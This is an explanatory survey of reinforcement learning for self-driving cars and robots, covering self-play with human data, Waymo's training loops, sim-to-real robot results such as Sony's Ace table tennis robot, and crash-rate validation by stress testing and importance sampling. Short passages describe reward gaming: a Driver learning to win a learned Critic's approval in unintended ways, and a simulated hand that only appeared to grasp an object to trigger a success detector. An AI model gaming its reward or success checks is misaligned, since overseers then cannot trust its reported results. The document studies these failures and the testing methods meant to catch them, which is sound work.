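|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| With 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| With 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
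| With 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation alone, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training with thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation policy trained on about 2,500 times as much human data. However, cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes without any incident barely changed.

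The clearest gain was in how the cars drove. Discounted reward encourages haste, and policies trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored ones. The anchored cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and waited at junctions. The collisions they caused were usually milder, and the share in which a vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%.

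Replayed drivers can't be confused by an odd manoeuvre or brake in surprise, so this is a limited test of driving among people. The team also trained some policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rate in the replay test, at 0.2 to 0.3%, but collided more than the anchored policies when driving among their own copies, perhaps because they had learned to rely on traffic that never reacts. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to 2.1 to 2.8%, although in some of these scenes a replayed car cut in so abruptly that hardly any response could have helped.

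### Waymo's 2022 experiment

Researchers at Waymo and Google had already combined human driving with reward, in the opposite proportions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximised

expected return + λ × average of log π(human's action | state)

The second term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to what the human did. It guides the car in ordinary traffic, where there are plenty of recordings, while the return matters most in rare situations. The reward function could therefore be short, penalising the car only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, or for leaving the road.

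A separate program picked out the 1% of scenes most likely to end in a collision or near miss. In these scenes, the combined policy crashed or left the road in 2.59% of cases, 38% less often than the best imitation method, at 4.21%. Reinforcement learning alone failed in 4.33%. Over all scenes, however, the imitation method failed slightly less often, in 2.45% of cases against 2.81%, and covered 97% of the distance the human drivers did, compared with 88% for the combined policy. So reward helped in situations with few recordings to learn from. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car noticeably less safe.

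In this experiment too, the other road users followed their recorded paths. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 of the combined policy's failures and found that in 15 of them, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car left the human driver's original path. The experiment is useful as history, but it doesn't show what software Waymo's cars use today.

### Learning from camera images

All the policies so far received a list of objects as input. A policy that works from camera images needs a much larger network, and the simulator has to render an image for every car at every step. One way to limit this computation is to train by imitation first and use reinforcement learning only in a final stage. Some members of the Gigapixel team, described below, did this in 2025 with a model called Poutine.

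Gigapixel is a simulator that makes self-play from images affordable by drawing very crude ones. Vehicles and people are boxes, lane markings are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a camera-based policy with it in three stages:

1. A small teacher network learns to drive by PPO and self-play, following Gigaflow's recipe. It receives exact positions instead of images.
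2. A larger student network, which sees only the drawn images, controls every vehicle in the scene. At each point, the program copies the simulation, lets the teacher drive on from there and trains the student to plan the same path.
3. The part of the student that interprets images learns to handle real photographs. It trains on pairs, each with a real camera image and a drawing of the same scene, until both produce the same internal signals. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

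The middle stage is a version of DAgger in which the expert is a program, so the expert can label millions of situations. In a test with a simpler network, this method needed roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images to reach the same score.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, which rebuilds real street scenes from photographs. Their policy scored 38.5 out of 100, and the same network trained on human driving scored 35.7. With a simpler planner that proposes one path instead of choosing among 64, the scores were 33.2 and 20.7. Most of this larger advantage came from the corrections. When the student controlled only one car in each scene during training, the simpler planner still scored 30.1, so self-play added about three points.

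The human-trained network did better on the most hostile scenes, scoring 32.5 against the self-play policy's 21.6. According to the team, it tended to drive fast and so outran vehicles that were trying to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. In collisions, the human-trained network was travelling at 5.3 m/s on average and the self-play policy at 2.0 m/s.

The crude drawings leave out debris, rain and unusual obstacles, so the policy gets no practice with them. The teacher also has information that the student lacks. If a cyclist is hidden behind a van, the teacher brakes, and the student has to learn to brake for no visible reason. The score of 38.5 is the best on this benchmark but still far from what a car would need on the road.

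### How Waymo uses simulated reward

Waymo, which carries passengers in cars without a driver, has described where reinforcement learning fits in its software. The software has three main parts. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator produces traffic and sensor readings for the Driver to practise with, and the Critic rates the driving. Waymo builds all three from one large model. It adapts this model into a "teacher" for each job, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate the teachers, because the large models are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

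Training uses two loops. The inner loop, which uses the Simulator and the Critic, is the reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and adds them to the Driver's training data.
3. The Simulator tests the updated Driver, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
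4. Waymo releases the update after a safety review.

The outer loop supplies Waymo with real situations that its own software encountered while driving, which Gigaflow lacks. Waymo used to depend on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless trips now provide far more miles than those recordings do.

A learned Critic's judgments are, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy for good driving, and the Driver may learn to get favourable judgments in ways nobody intended. Because the Driver, Simulator and Critic come from one model, they may also share errors. If the model underestimates how suddenly a child might run into the road, the Simulator may rarely generate a child who does so, and the Critic may not penalise a car that passes too fast. Records from real trips can expose such an error if a person or an automated system recognises it.

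The onboard validation layer can stop a policy from carrying out bad behavior it has learned, but the layer may not be fully independent of the Driver. Waymo says its main model produces both the list of objects that makes such checks possible and signals for validating the path. If the model misses a pedestrian, the check could miss them too, unless the layer has another source of information.

Waymo's account does not settle that question. It also omits the reward terms, the model sizes, the layer's rules for accepting or rejecting a path, how often the layer rejects one, and what the car does after a rejection. Outsiders therefore can't check the reward function for loopholes like the one at Tartu's stop lines, or work out how many of the policy's mistakes the layer catches.

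PlusAI, which develops software for self-driving trucks, describes a similar arrangement in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Its planner starts from more than 7 million miles of human driving, then practises on simulated motorways among cars and trucks that learned by self-play. Engineers can create difficult situations by making, say, 60% of the vehicles change lanes at once. On the truck, a layer called Guardrails checks several candidate paths for collisions before the planner chooses one. PlusAI wrote this description before the system's commercial launch and included no test results, so it is evidence of how the company trains its trucks but not of how safely they drive without a person on board.

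## Learned control on physical robots

A simulator score doesn't show how well a policy will work on a real machine, and neither Waymo nor PlusAI reveals how much simulated practice improves its vehicles' driving. Robot experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can run a learned policy on hardware and count how often it succeeds.

Engineers can train the policy in a simulator and copy the finished network to the robot. Simulated practice is fast and can't break anything, but the policy may work less well on the robot because the simulator doesn't match the real world exactly. This mismatch is called the sim-to-real gap. Alternatively, the robot can practise the real task. It then learns from real physics, but attempts can't be sped up and each one may break something.

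### From the simulator to the machine

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is a well-known test of domain randomisation. OpenAI used PPO to train a policy for a humanlike robot hand in a simulator that varied the cube's size, the friction and many other properties. The simulator varied almost nothing at first. The training program then widened a property's range when the policy did well at the edge of it, and narrowed the range when the policy did badly there. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

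On the real hand, the policy made at least half of the moves needed to solve a thoroughly scrambled cube in 6 of 10 attempts, and all of them in 2. A policy trained with ranges that engineers had set manually never got halfway in 10 attempts. The policy learned only to handle the cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube measured their angles.

Randomisation can make a policy too cautious. A car trained for every surface from ice to dry tarmac may brake early on all of them, unless it can tell which one it is on. Engineers can narrow the ranges by measuring the real machine. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose springy joints are hard to describe with equations. They recorded less than four minutes of leg movement, trained a small network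 to predict the turning force each joint produced, and built that network into the simulator. A policy trained in this simulator ran at 1.5 m/s on the real robot, about 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

A simulator also contains information that a robot's sensors can't supply, such as how slippery the ground is. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues first trained a teacher policy that received the exact shape and friction of the ground. They then trained a student policy to choose the same actions from a short history of the robot's joint and body movements. If a foot slips, the slip appears in this history, so the student can adjust without measuring friction. The student controlled ANYmal robots in four 60-minute missions at an underground robotics competition, and its walking never failed.

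The teacher can be an ordinary program instead of a learned policy. *ReinforceGen* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a program that reads an object's exact position from the simulator and calculates where a robot arm's gripper should go. A student network learns to predict the same target from what the robot can observe. The teacher's predictions guide the arm at first, and the student's guide it later, as in DAgger. The full system, which also used 10 human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, succeeded in 70% of attempts on a real arm without further training, 2.8 times the rate of the best earlier method.

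In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. They trained its policy in simulation with PPO and then flew it on the real track. They used measurements of real flight to model errors in the simulated motion and in the drone's estimates of its own position, added these errors to the simulator, and continued training.

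The autonomous drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, beating them 5–4, 4–3 and 6–3. In its ten defeats, it collided with the opponent four times, hit a gate four times and was slower twice. It used only onboard sensors, but it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots need about 220. It had trained for one indoor track in constant light, and it could not carry on after a crash, whereas the human pilots sometimes could.

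### How Ace plays table tennis

In table tennis, a robot must respond to an opponent who is trying to make it miss. Ace, a robot arm that Sony began developing in 2020, plays by the sport's official rules on a full-sized table. The ball can travel at more than 20 m/s and spin more than 160 times a second, and the spin curves its flight and changes its bounce.

Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes a robot that tracks the ball with twelve sensors around the court. Nine are high-speed cameras, which locate the ball 200 times a second. The other three are event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, so they can follow movement that would blur an ordinary image. Mirrors keep these three sensors pointed at the ball, and the system measures the ball's spin from the motion of its printed logo.

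Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, takes 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to movement, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite players, according to *Inside Project Ace* (2026). A ball at 20 m/s travels 40 cm in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 m in a human's, which is well over the length of the table. Human players therefore have to anticipate fast shots from their opponent's movements, while Ace can respond to the ball.

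Sony trained Ace's policy for returning the ball entirely in simulation, then put it on the arm without further training. The simulated rallies started from situations recorded in human play. During training, the critic received perfect information from the simulator, while the policy received only the kind of readings that the real sensors supply. The critic's better estimates helped the policy learn to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path, and Ace doesn't need the critic during a match. This method avoids one weakness of teacher and student training, in which a student may have to copy reactions to things it can't see.

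In April 2025 the table tennis robot Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against them. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that it lost to both professionals but won one game. The professionals exploited its limited reach and speed and its trouble with extreme or deceptive shots.

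Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second (about 72 turns per second), which is less than half the spin the strongest players can produce.

### Ace's matches against professionals in 2026

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025, when it won three of four matches against two elite players and two professionals. It then played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. The game scores in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) add up to 17 wins in 24 best-of-three matches.

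| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0 of 3 | No |

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, similarly thought the robot might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She found it made no mistakes in steady rallies but expected that a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

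Ace won 7 of its 10 matches with outside umpires and 10 of the other 14, which is about the same rate. Several games are listed as 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead. Either the list leaves out the points after 10–10 or these games used a shorter format.

All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to find a weakness like the ring trick that beats KataGo. Ono, the lowest-ranked player, won all three of his matches, so a player's style may matter as much as ranking.

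### What learning contributed to Ace

Reinforcement learning produced only part of Ace's game. The system divides the work as follows:

- **Tracking:** the cameras and event-based sensors estimate the ball's position, speed and spin.
- **Returning the ball:** a policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the arm.
- **Choosing a shot:** in the 2026 version, the program samples one of nine combinations of aim and spin and passes it to the policy.
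- **Serving:** a separate search program finds good serves in simulation, and the team then tests them on the robot.

In April 2025, Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who scored 8 directly from theirs. Ace's serve points are evidence of how well the search program and the arm work, not the reinforcement learning. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says most of the reinforcement learning is for the skill of hitting the ball, and that tactics and strategy can still improve.

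In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, argues that Ace's all-seeing cameras leave a two-eyed human little chance. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in the same article that the team kept the arm's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's so that the robot would have to win by playing well. His reply deals more with the arm than with the cameras Billingsley objects to. Ace reacts in a tenth of the time a human takes, and its cameras watch the ball from nine positions around the court at once, which no human can do.

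The table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 also relied on outside cameras. They had none of their own and used ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

Fast sensing doesn't move an arm, however, and Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says that nobody could program a robot by hand to play table tennis. The match results can't test his claim, because they don't include a conventional controller with the same cameras and arm. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because Sony changed several things between the two sets of matches:

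- The policy network doubled in size to 4.5 million parameters, and the critic grew eightfold to 51.5 million.
- Training included shots from earlier matches against strong players, and a new reward for moving into position early.
- The simulator received better models of the ball's flight and of its contact with table and racket.
- The arm lost more than 4 kg and gained stronger motors in two joints.
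- The time needed to detect the ball fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

The larger networks earned substantially more reward in simulation, but nobody has measured how many real matches that was worth.

Ace's matches also showed that the simulator overestimated air resistance at high speed, so very fast shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team noticed this only when stronger opponents made the rallies faster. Ace also learned to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do. The team dislikes this habit, which may limit the variety of Ace's shots.

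### How RECAP learns from practice

A shirt is harder to simulate than a table tennis ball because cloth bends in so many ways. For tasks like folding shirts, a robot can practise on the real objects instead. It usually starts by copying people, since a policy that began with random movements would almost never fold anything.

RECAP is a method of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model that controls two arms. The reward is −1 for each time step, success ends the attempt with no further penalty, and failure brings a large penalty. In an attempt that succeeds, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps still needed.

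A value network learns to predict this number from camera images and the instruction. The program then scores each stretch of behaviour by its advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after N steps − value now

Suppose the network predicts that an espresso will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 900 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot has instead gripped the coffee holder at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250. This assigns the penalty to the bad grip, even though the robot will fail only later, when it tries to fit the holder into the machine.

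Training has four stages:

1. The value network and the policy learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots. The program labels each action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" if not, and the policy learns to reproduce the action that goes with each label. This is offline reinforcement learning, which uses recordings and requires no new attempts.
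2. The policy learns one task from further demonstrations, all labelled positive.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
4. The program retrains the value network on all the data for the task, relabels the robot's actions and retrains the policy. The expert's corrections always count as positive.

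Stages 3 and 4 can repeat. Each round starts from the networks produced in stage 1, which prevents drift over several rounds. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that was associated with good results.

The corrections resemble those in DAgger because they show the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. Labelling also avoids a problem with PPO, which needs the probability of each action under the old and new policies. These probabilities are hard to calculate because the model builds its movements by gradually refining random noise. A version of PPO did much worse than RECAP when both were trained on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. But PPO is designed to learn from attempts by the current policy, and most of this data came from earlier policies.

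### RECAP on coffee, laundry and boxes

Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with training the same model only on recordings and demonstrations. It also cut failures by about half. Success rates were at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The team tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so these rates don't predict how well it would do elsewhere.

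Amin and colleagues give the results as rates with standard errors, without a count of test attempts. They do report how much practice some of them required:

| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to correct | About 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |
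| Folding a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second. The third experiment always started with the shirt in a position that the earlier policy often failed to handle. Its 97% success rate therefore shows that practice can remove a known fault, not that the robot folds 97% of all shirts correctly.

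The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without interruption. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes other long runs in which the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. Each run was a single demonstration, so it shows that the robot can work for hours but not how often it would do so.

### RL-100 and its 1,000 successes

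Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, report a higher success rate on eight narrower tasks, each with its own policy. Each policy first learns by imitating human demonstrations. It then improves over several rounds of offline learning, in which the robot records its attempts and the program trains on the recordings. The program accepts a new policy only if an estimate from the recorded data predicts an improvement. A short period of live practice then targets the rare failures that remain.

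These policies also turn noise into an action in a series of small steps. Lei and colleagues treat each step as a separate decision whose probability they can calculate, so they can use PPO's clipped objective. All the steps that produce an action share its advantage. They then train a second version of the policy to produce the action in a single step, which makes the robot react faster.

| Task | Imitation alone | After offline rounds | After live practice, both versions |
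|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 32 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Bowling | 40 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Pouring | 24 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Folding a towel | 34 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 300 of 300 |
| Unscrewing a nut | 35 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| Removing the used orange | 38 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
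| Folding a box | 24 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

The 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts were spread across 15 combinations of task and policy version, most of them tested 50 times. A policy that fails several per cent of the time could still succeed 50 times in a row. The team didn't test the single-step version on removing the orange, because its movements might have been unsafe.

Performance fell when conditions changed. Without retraining, the policies succeeded in 80 to 100% of attempts when, for example, the robot poured water instead of nuts or folded a towel of an unfamiliar shape. With a new container, the pouring robot succeeded only 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of further training. The juicing robot, however, served customers for about seven hours without a failure in a shopping mall where it had not trained.

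### Practising only the hardest part

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing. RECAP uses an average of about 200 GPU-hours per round. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) keeps the large model fixed during practice and trains a much smaller policy to adjust the large model's movements. The large model condenses its internal description of the scene into a short summary, called an RL token. The small policy receives the token and the large model's proposed movement, and outputs a corrected movement. A penalty keeps the corrected movement close to the proposed one unless the small policy's critic predicts that a change will help.

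The small networks can update hundreds of times a second on the robot, so the robot can improve after each attempt. Physical Intelligence used the method for the most delicate parts of four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a network cable, and plugging in a power cord. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 cm from the robot's grip, so a slight turn of the wrist can make it miss the screw.

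For the network cable, the median length of an attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot remotely. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. The company reports the results as percentages without giving the number of attempts. People would also probably be much faster with their own hands than by remote control.

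### What practice on hardware costs

The network cable policy learned from 15 minutes of robot data, but training took two hours because resets and other overheads took up the rest of the time. A program can reset most simulators instantly, but with a physical robot, somebody has to unfold the shirt or refill the cup. Lei and colleagues call resets and recovery a practical bottleneck. Attempts themselves can also be slow. RECAP's box policy had up to ten minutes for each one, so a round of 960 attempts could take as much as 160 robot-hours.

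Robots that learn on hardware depend heavily on human examples. Across the eight RL-100 tasks, people recorded a total of 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots then made about 7,000 attempts in 85 hours. OpenAI's robotic hand, which learned without demonstrations, needed 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Practice also wears out motors and gears, and trying unfamiliar movements can damage the robot or the objects around it. Starting from demonstrations reduces both problems, because the policy explores close to what people did. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that a single demonstration can be enough for simple tasks such as pushing a cube or walking around boxes. The method penalises the policy only when its action differs from the demonstrated one by more than a set amount. The robot can therefore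 improve on a clumsy demonstration without trying movements far from it.

A robot that stays close to human movements can still be unsafe. A person can stop an attempt early, as RL-100's operators could, but only if they notice the danger in time. Ace's players at first wore helmets, pads and glasses, and they stopped wearing some of this equipment only after the robot passed further validation and received a safety certification.

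A physical robot's task also has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply the reward. In seven of RL-100's eight tasks, a supervisor presses a key when the robot succeeds. RECAP relies on people to judge, for example, whether the laundry is neatly folded. A learned success detector would save this labour, but a policy can learn to trigger it without completing the task, as the simulated hand did in 2017 when it only appeared to grasp an object. Zhou and colleagues therefore used hand-written success tests while training their robot's skills in simulation, where a program can check the exact position of every object.

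These rewards cover only what their designers thought to score. RECAP's reward depends on time and success, and RL-100's usual reward also penalises jerky movements. Neither penalises coming too close to a person, so a robot that folds shirts faster by swinging its arms past somebody's face would score higher. Engineers have to prevent this separately, for instance with limits on speed and force or a safety filter.

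## Testing a driverless car before release

A person can stop a practising robot when it does something dangerous, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its developer has to judge the risk before the car first drives alone. Most tests cover the whole car, not just its learned components. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to train simulated road users to expose the car's weaknesses.

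### From scenario libraries to a safety case

A scenario library is a collection of situations that the car must handle. Engineers take them from crash reports, recorded drives and imagination. For example, a cyclist might ride out from behind a parked van. Engineers then vary the car's speed, the cyclist's speed, the van's position and other properties. Five properties with ten values each give 100,000 versions of the scene, and ten properties give 10 billion, which is too many to test.

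The developer also needs a standard for passing. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Waymo uses for conflicts started by other road users. Waymo tests the car and a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the road in the same scenarios, then compares whether each crashes and how badly somebody would probably be hurt.

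Developers run most scenarios in simulation and a few on a closed course, where a real car encounters dummies or other test vehicles. Closed-course tests involve real brakes, tyres and sensor noise, but each run takes minutes and somebody has to set it up. The simulations use both replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, and reactive traffic, which may not react as people would.

The car then drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. When that person takes over, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Engineers can simulate the next few seconds as if the person had not taken over, and Waymo includes collisions in these simulations in its predicted crash rate. Part of the evidence from road tests therefore also depends on a simulator.

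A safety case combines these results into one argument. The main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk in a certain city at up to 45 mph. A supporting claim might be that the car avoids cyclists who appear from behind parked vehicles. The evidence could be thousands of simulated runs, dozens of track runs, and measurements showing that the simulated brakes match the real ones. If the measurements are wrong, a reviewer can see which claims depend on them.

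### Adaptive stress testing

A random sample of the 10 billion versions would mostly contain scenes that the car handles easily. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the scenes where it fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph.

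Their adversary controls how the pedestrian accelerates. It also controls the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, so it can combine an unusual step with a sensor error. It receives these rewards:

- 0 when the car hits the pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between them, if the attempt ends without a collision
- −log(1 + M) for every other step, where M is how far the disturbance is from what the model of pedestrians and sensors predicts, measured roughly in standard deviations

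The second reward makes almost any collision score higher than no collision, and gives the adversary credit for near misses while it is learning. The third steers it towards collisions that need only slightly unusual behaviour. Without it, the adversary could make the pedestrian sprint into the car.

The third reward is only a proxy for probability, and it can rank two disturbances in the wrong order. The adversary loses 6.9 points for ten steps that are each one standard deviation from normal, but only 2.3 points for a single step nine standard deviations from normal. Under the bell curve that the team assumed, the ten small deviations are far more probable than the single large one. Koren and colleagues compared their results by the likelihood of the collisions, which would show whether the adversary had exploited this mismatch.

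The researchers tried two ways of training the adversary, tree search and a neural network, and both found collisions in all three arrangements of pedestrians. The collisions the network found were more likely to occur, and it found them in fewer simulated steps. However, collisions were easy to find because the car's simple driving program ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The pedestrians were also modeled simply, as keeping a steady course on average whatever the car did.

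In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

### Importance sampling

A stress test finds examples of crashes but does not show how often they would happen. To estimate that, a developer could simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Suppose the true probability is one in a million per run. After n runs, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is about

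1 / √(n × probability)

For a standard error of 10%, the developer needs about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes crashes more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular run x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Each crash then counts as p(x) / q(x) of a crash:

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × sum over all crashes of p(x) / q(x)

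Suppose the altered traffic raises the probability of a crash to one in a hundred, and every crash has the same weight, 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs, about 100 will end in a crash. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives an estimated crash probability of about one in a million. The standard error is again about 10%, from a ten-thousandth as many runs.

Unequal weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose half of the real crashes involve cyclists and the designer made only the other half more common. Crashes with cyclists still happen once in two million runs, so 199 out of 200 batches of 10,000 runs won't include one. In those batches, the developer will estimate the crash rate at about half its true value, and the calculated error will look small. In the remaining batch, a single cyclist crash with a weight of 1 will push the estimate to about 100 times the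 true value, which brings the average across all batches back to the true rate.

Long runs cause a similar problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of every decision in it. If a driver normally cuts in dangerously with probability 0.001 in any second, and the test raises this to 0.1, a second with a cut-in has a weight of 0.01 and a second without one has a weight of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. After 10 seconds without a cut-in, the weight of the run is 2.8. After 100, it is about 34,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The altered traffic should therefore differ from normal driving only at the few moments when that could cause a crash.

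### The study by Feng and colleagues

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to choose those moments. All the vehicles normally follow a model of recorded human driving. At each step, a program picks the vehicle best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to cause it. A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle makes that manoeuvre. During training, each crash reduces the network's reward in proportion to that crash's weights, so the network learns to produce traffic in which crashes have small weights. This reduces the error of the estimate.

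Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because most driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful steps, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and linked the remaining steps together. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlling eight cars learned to make the tested car crash when trained this way, but made no progress when trained on the full data.

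The table gives the number of runs needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
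| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The first test comp
ared its weighted crash rates with those from ordinary runs. In 234 million ordinary runs, the car crashed 0.158 times per million runs. In the trained traffic it crashed in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with the ordinary ones within the precision of the test. About 9,400 runs would have been enough if the weights had been equal, but they varied, so the test took 91,000.

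The track tests used a Lincoln saloon running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a real track while a computer added virtual vehicles to what it perceived. The reduction in testing appears very large, but nobody could drive the car round a track 25 million times to check the estimate, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the simulated motorway.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from their simulated ordinary traffic. The estimates will match real roads only if p is right. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as drivers in the model do, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cutting in will be about ten times too low, however small the standard error. The study also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather.

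Later work has tried to loosen these restrictions. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that importance sampling commonly relies on simplified models of chance events, which can make the traffic less realistic. Its method searches over the complete paths of the other vehicles and penalizes departures from normal driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses blame, which matters because a crash the car couldn't have avoided gives engineers little to fix.

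### When a simulated result counts

Engineers can check a simulated failure by restaging it on a track. If it turns out to be an artefact of the simulator, they have lost some time. They can trust a simulated pass only if the simulator would have shown a real failure. To trust an estimated crash rate, they also need the simulator to produce each dangerous situation as often as it occurs on real roads.

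The Waymo World Model generates scenes for Waymo's simulator and is most useful for finding failures. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move the other road users, or change what the car did in a recorded drive to see what would have happened. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up.

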